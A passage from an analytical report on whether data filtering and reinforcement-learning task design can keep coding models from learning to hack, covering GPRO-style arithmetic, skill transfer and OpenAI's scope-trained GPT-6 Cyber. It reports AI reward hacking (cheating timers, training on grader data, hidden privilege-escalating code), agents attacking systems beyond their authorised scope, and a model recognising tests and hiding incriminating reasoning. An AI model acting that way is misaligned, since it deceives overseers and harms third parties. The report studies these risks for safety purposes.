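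The original model never refused on the hacking tests, so refusals don't explain its low scores. Most failures came from poor general skill at long tasks. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on CTFs did so little, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agent skills. These results suggest that hacking practice adds little when a model's main weakness is something else.

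Hacking practice can still bring clear gains, as it did in the CTF-Dojo training described earlier, perhaps because those models started with less practice at long tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and a small training set with no newly discovered flaws in real software. If gpt-oss's original RL already included security tasks, training on another 264 would also have added less.

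The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the plans for the experiment and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One was to report which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven suggestions for bringing out the model's skill, but only two of its six suggestions for further tests.

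Attackers can also improve parts of an agent other than the model's weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) combined training with several other kinds of improvement and, with eight GPU-hours of compute, raised an agent's score on a set of high-school CTFs by over 40% relative to its starting level.

### A strong programmer might learn hacking quickly

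The gpt-oss experiment used a model that is weak by late-2026 standards. The failures that limited it are much rarer in current models, so training on the same 264 CTFs might now have a larger effect. A larger effect would be a problem even for a method that removes hacking skill completely.

Suppose that writing exploits requires 1,000 separate pieces of knowledge and technique. A model that is weak at programming has 200 of them from ordinary programming and has to learn 800, while a strong one has 950 and has to learn only 50. If a filter had kept every exploit out of both models' training data, neither would have a hidden skill to recover, and both would have a relative recovery effort of 1. Yet an attacker could teach the strong model with about a sixteenth of the effort. Developers therefore need to know the absolute recovery effort, which shows whether an attacker has the resources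 to add the skill, as well as the relative effort, which shows whether the method removed it.

RL should make the difference larger, because it needs some successes to reward, and a model that programs well is more likely to get an exploit to work occasionally.

Programming skill helps much less with biology or medicine than with hacking. The slow recovery of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* and the token-filtering experiments is therefore a poor guide to how long a filtered coding model would take to learn exploits.

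The evidence that models can learn hacking with little training is also incomplete. The CTF-Dojo models had a head start from pretraining, and the model that Li and colleagues trained on exploit development never got past the browser's sandbox. Until a model's general skill is very high, it may still need a lot of training to learn the last steps of an exploit. To test this, researchers would have to train filtered models at several levels of general skill and measure how much hacking practice each one needs. If the amount falls steeply as general skill rises, a little practice could undo the effect of filtering in next year's model, even if the same filter works on this year's.

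Kimi K3.1 Pro would be an obvious model to test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let outsiders fine-tune the model on the security tasks that the company left out. As of early December, no one seems to have published such a test. Moonshot's own exploit test would leave little room to measure recovery, because the released model already scores within ten points of the version trained with security data. A harder test might show a larger gap, but outsiders would need Moonshot either to run it on the version trained with security data too or to release that version's weights, and releasing them would defeat the purpose of the filter.

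## Can the design of reinforcement learning tasks limit what is learned?

A developer who keeps some security tasks in reinforcement learning can still choose what each environment contains and what it rewards. For instance, the tasks could reward repairing software but never attacking it. Whether this would limit attack skill depends on what a model learns from a successful attempt besides how to produce the rewarded result.

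### What one update strengthens

A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used it with 16 attempts per task, scoring each attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better that attempt did than the group, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$:

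$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The formula leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each change. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct patch makes the model more likely to repeat everything it did on the way, including reading the code, forming a guess, running a debugger and trying again.

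Suppose 4 of 16 attempts to repair a bug succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.58. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain a given step shows roughly how strongly the update encourages it:

| Step | Successes with the step | Failures with the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file named in the bug report | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Run a debugger on the crash | 4 | 3 | +5.2 |
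| Rename a variable for no reason | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Write a patch without reproducing the crash | 0 | 9 | −5.2 |

Over many tasks, the effects of useless steps mostly cancel out, and the habits that lead to success grow stronger. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

### The steps that repair and attack share

In the earlier example, a program copied messages into a storage area too small to hold them. An attempt to repair it might go through the first seven steps below. The last four are needed only for an exploit.

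| Step | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Read the code that handles messages | Both |
| Guess that nothing checks the length | Both |
| Send a message of 300 characters to test the guess | Both |
| Use a debugger to see what the extra characters changed | Both |
| Drop a wrong guess and try another | Both |
| Add a length check | Maintainer |
| Confirm that ordinary messages still arrive | Maintainer |
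| Find a neighbouring value worth overwriting | Attacker |
| Put a chosen value there | Attacker |
| Get around address shuffling and the sandbox | Attacker |
| Make the program run chosen instructions | Attacker |

In a repair task, the model rarely takes the steps an attacker would, and it gets no reward for them when it does. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce those steps, which is the best reason to think that environment design could help limit what the model learns.

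Better performance on the shared steps still makes a complete exploit more likely. Suppose a model gets each of the five shared steps right 80% of the time and each of the four attack steps right 50% of the time. It then completes $0.8^5 \times 0.5^4$, or about 2%, of its exploits. If repair training raises the shared steps to 95%, the model completes nearly 5%. Even perfect performance on the shared steps would raise this only to about 6%. But that limit holds only if the attack steps stay at 50%, and Claude Opus 5 got much better at those steps too, without deliberate security training.

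### Choosing the subjects

The simplest design choice is which subjects to include. Kimi K3.1 Pro still made most of its gain in exploit skill when trained without security tasks, and experiments on other subjects help explain why.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. They fine-tuned one copy to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. Another copy had RL, with a reward for the right final answer. They then tested both on other subjects:

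| Test | Before | Fine-tuned on solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics, with no programming tasks, raised the model's programming score by 10.9 points. Training the model to imitate solutions helped almost as much on most of the mathematics tests, but made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models from other developers, and again the gains from RL carried over to other subjects more consistently.

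The paper's summary measure of transfer is less trustworthy than the individual scores. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. The RL model scored 79.6 on this index, while a second fine-tuned copy scored 741.5, mainly because it barely improved at mathematics, which made the divisor small. The planning test also dominates the index. All the trained copies scored between 65 and 70 on that test, and their gains may be large because the untrained model had trouble with the answer format. Without the planning test, the RL model's index would fall to about 15.

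Huan and colleagues also compared the words that each kind of training made more likely. RL mainly affected words such as "But" and "So", which often introduce a correction or a conclusion, while fine-tuning affected many words unrelated to the problem. If RL on mathematics strengthens a model's habit of checking and correcting its reasoning, that would help explain why programming improves, and hacking would probably benefit too.

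The damage from fine-tuning may also help explain why the coding model SWE-agent-LM did so badly at CTFs. A developer could get a narrow model this way, but it would lack hacking skill only because it had become worse at most things.

Cheng and colleagues found that some subjects benefit more than others from training on different subjects. They used RL to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one of six subjects, or on all 18,000 tasks. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's output without running it) hardly improved unless the model practised them. On one type of logic puzzle, three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less, compared with 39.4% for a model of the same size that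 had practised such puzzles.

The simulation result is especially relevant to hacking because a large part of finding flaws is working out what a program will do with unusual input. Practice at writing programs evidently did little to improve the ability to trace them by hand, but an attacker can do some of the tracing with a debugger.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that a model gets better at a subject through RL on other subjects when it saw plenty of that subject in pretraining, because RL then brings out knowledge the model already has. This is a guess, since they didn't measure how much of each subject the models had seen. If it's right, developers might be able to combine data filtering with the design of RL tasks. Removing exploit write-ups from pretraining might make exploitation more like the logic puzzles, so that RL on coding would no longer improve it much. Moonshot removed security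 material only from the later stages, so its results don't test this.

Even within programming and mathematics, training on other subjects improved scores much less on the hardest tests than on the easy ones. The results for Opus 5 fit this pattern, since it nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for the next, so this limit would weaken as general skill grows.

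Making the training tasks harder isn't a good way to keep skills narrow. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on competition mathematics, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on the full range of difficulty. But it scored lower on simple programming tasks, at 73.1% compared with 82.3%.

Training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. If security behaves like these subjects, a developer could add security tasks to the training without losing much performance in the other subjects, and would have little commercial reason to leave them out.

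These were small models answering questions, mostly in a single reply. The 2026 experiments on coding and office tasks, described earlier, are closer to how companies train agents now. Skills transferred broadly in those experiments, and nothing in the results suggests that hacking would be an exception.

### Choosing tools, materials and rewards

Designers also choose whether to give the model a program's source code. Maintainers usually have it, but people who attack commercial software often have only the compiled version and must reverse-engineer it by working out what its machine instructions do. If every environment supplied source code, the model would get little practice at reverse-engineering. This should do little harm to its ordinary programming, though people who analyse malicious software need the skill too. We can still only guess whether the restriction would work. According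 to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse-engineering parts of the phone's system, but in its general description of Astra's training, OpenAI doesn't say whether the model practised on compiled programs.

Restricting tools would do more harm, because a model trained without a debugger or a command line would learn less about repairing programs as well as about exploits. Training in a single harness would make skills narrower, but the model would then work poorly with customers' own tools.

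Another option is to confine each task to one machine. A model would then get no practice at moving through a network, which system administrators also need to do. It might be better to allow networks but leave out defenders that the model has to avoid. Staying unnoticed has no benefit in ordinary engineering, so a model that never practices it should lose little general skill.

Irregular's tests give some support for this. They include 22 short challenges in three areas, and the average success rates changed as follows between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

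| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra was much better than the other model at other kinds of hacking but about the same at avoiding detection, which had by far the most room to improve. We'd expect this if models need to practise evasion itself to get better at it. But the result comes from a handful of challenges, some of which may have been too hard for either model, and neither company has said whether the models practised evasion.

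The choice of reward probably matters more than the tools. An environment can reward a model for writing a patch that passes the tests, finding an input that crashes the program, or taking control of the program. Rewarding crashes trains a skill that is useful for ordinary testing, without rewarding the further steps that only an attacker needs. But Xiaomi's larger MiMo model, whose security tasks rewarded only crashes, still improved a great deal at exploitation. Measuring the effect of the reward would require training identical models on the same bugs and varying only the reward.

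Partial credit also affects what a model learns. A model that never completes an exploit learns nothing from a reward for complete exploits, but it could learn from points for each step. The step-by-step checks in *ExploitBench* were built for testing, but a developer could easily use them as a reward. A developer who wants to avoid teaching exploitation should keep such checks out of training.

Developers could also penalize a model whenever it starts turning a crash into an exploit. This would make the model less likely to take those steps during training, but it would probably work like refusal training and leave the ability in place for anyone who fine-tuned the model. A more ambitious idea is to combine RL with gradient routing, so that updates from security tasks change only a removable part of the model. But a successful attack also includes the steps used in general problem-solving,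 and the developer would want the rest of the model to keep those.

### Does cheating teach hacking?

Even a task with no security content can reward something like an attack if its scoring rule has a flaw. A model might edit the tests, read the answer from a file, or interfere with the program that measures its speed. If this raises the score, the training update makes the model more likely to repeat every step that led to the higher score.

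A machine learning researcher who writes as uberdavid argues in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack this way. On this view, Anthropic ran an enormous amount of RL on coding, in environments with many small flaws, and rewarded the model for noticing what the designers had wrongly assumed. Finding a vulnerability takes similar reasoning. This would reconcile the two earlier accounts of Mythos Preview, because the model could have had plenty of practice at attacks without Anthropic explicitly training it on hacking.

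The examples come from Anthropic's system card, and some look more like hacking than others:

- In a speed test, the model moved its work into a function that ran outside the timed period.
- In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it.
- In another task, it ran the same code again and again in the hope of a lucky measurement, as part of 160 extra experiments.
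- In one case, it inserted code into a configuration file to gain higher privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards.

A model that cheats by repeating a measurement until it comes out well learns nothing about breaking into a computer, but one that inserts code to gain privileges is using a real attack technique.

The arithmetic of GRPO makes the hypothesis more plausible, especially for hard tasks. If 15 honest attempts fail and one attempt succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the cheat gets an advantage of 3.87. If 12 of the honest attempts also succeed, its advantage is only 0.48. In this example, GRPO reinforces the cheat about eight times as strongly when the task is too hard to solve honestly. Developers tend to add harder tasks as their models improve, which may make this problem worse.

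However, the examples don't show that cheating produced the skill. A model that was already good at finding weaknesses would also cheat more, and more cleverly. The post's second argument is based on Anthropic research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many other ways. That research concerns what a model is inclined to do, and a model that is more willing to break rules isn't necessarily better at escaping a browser's sandbox. uberdavid calls the argument informed speculation and offers no experiment to test it.

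OpenAI's models provide some weak evidence against the idea that rewarded cheating is the main source of hacking skill. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes meant to make the model better behaved, including changes to grading during RL. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If rewarded cheating were the main source of hacking skill, one might expect Astra's to have improved less than it did. But Astra might have practised attacks in other ways. It might also hide its cheating better, since the card reports that it is less likely than Sol to mention incriminating things in its written reasoning.

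A university could afford to run a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same coding tasks, leaving known flaws in the graders for one copy and fixing them for the other. They would then compare the copies on security tasks that neither could pass by cheating. If the copy trained with flawed graders were better at hacking, developers could reduce hacking skill by fixing their graders. Unlike the other methods considered so far, this would probably improve general skill as well.

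### GPT-6 Cyber and the scope of an instruction

The last choice is what the instructions permit. An environment can tell the model which systems it may attack and penalise it for touching any others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra released in November 2026, to respect such limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds and confirms exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". This training limits what the model does, which is easy to confuse with limiting what it is able to do.

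OpenAI had a practical reason to work on this, because in July 2026 agents in its test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. Vague instructions may have contributed to another incident. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a simulated network in tests and gave it live internet access without explaining how it could use the internet. Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in.

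The main test of GPT-6 Cyber's conduct gives the model a hard task in an environment with supporting services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that, without safety instructions, the model committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when safety instructions were included.

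This drop of almost 80 times doesn't measure the effect of the scope training alone, because the two models were built on different earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on Sol and trained to find new vulnerabilities, chain exploits together and refuse less often. GPT-6 Cyber was built on Astra, which already behaved well on an earlier version of the test. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. GPT-6 Cyber may therefore have inherited most of its good behavior from Astra. Comparing the two on the same version of the test would show how much the extra training added.

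Astra's hacking skill rose while its violations fell. The exploit scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last row counts the challenges solved in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

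The same is true of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most security tasks, and an early search of Firefox with it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated highly severe. According to Riley, Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. OpenAI puts both in its highest category of cyber risk.

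OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber from Astra, a general model, specifically for vulnerability research. In Irregular's comparison, GPT-6 Cyber was only somewhat better than Astra, so Astra already had most of the skill before the specialised training began. Astra may have learned most of the relevant skills from general training, or OpenAI may already have given it a lot of security practice.

A low rate of violations in one test doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test given to Astra was contrived and easy to recognise, and that Astra did sometimes recognise it. OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Gooding reports that Astra violated its scope in independent tests, including by attempting attacks on the maintainers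 of open-source software. OpenAI's tests may also have been too small to rule out rare violations. A rate of 0.07% implies at least 1,300 runs, since a single violation in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. If the test with safety instructions had about as many runs, finding no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.2%, and a company might run millions of agents.

The user also sets the scope, so someone who wants to attack a hospital can tell the model that the hospital has authorised a security test. Training the model only to stay within its instructions would not prevent this. OpenAI therefore limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. A model's willingness to answer security requests is also easy to change. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that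 GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests, while Sol, the model it was built on, answered 1.5%.
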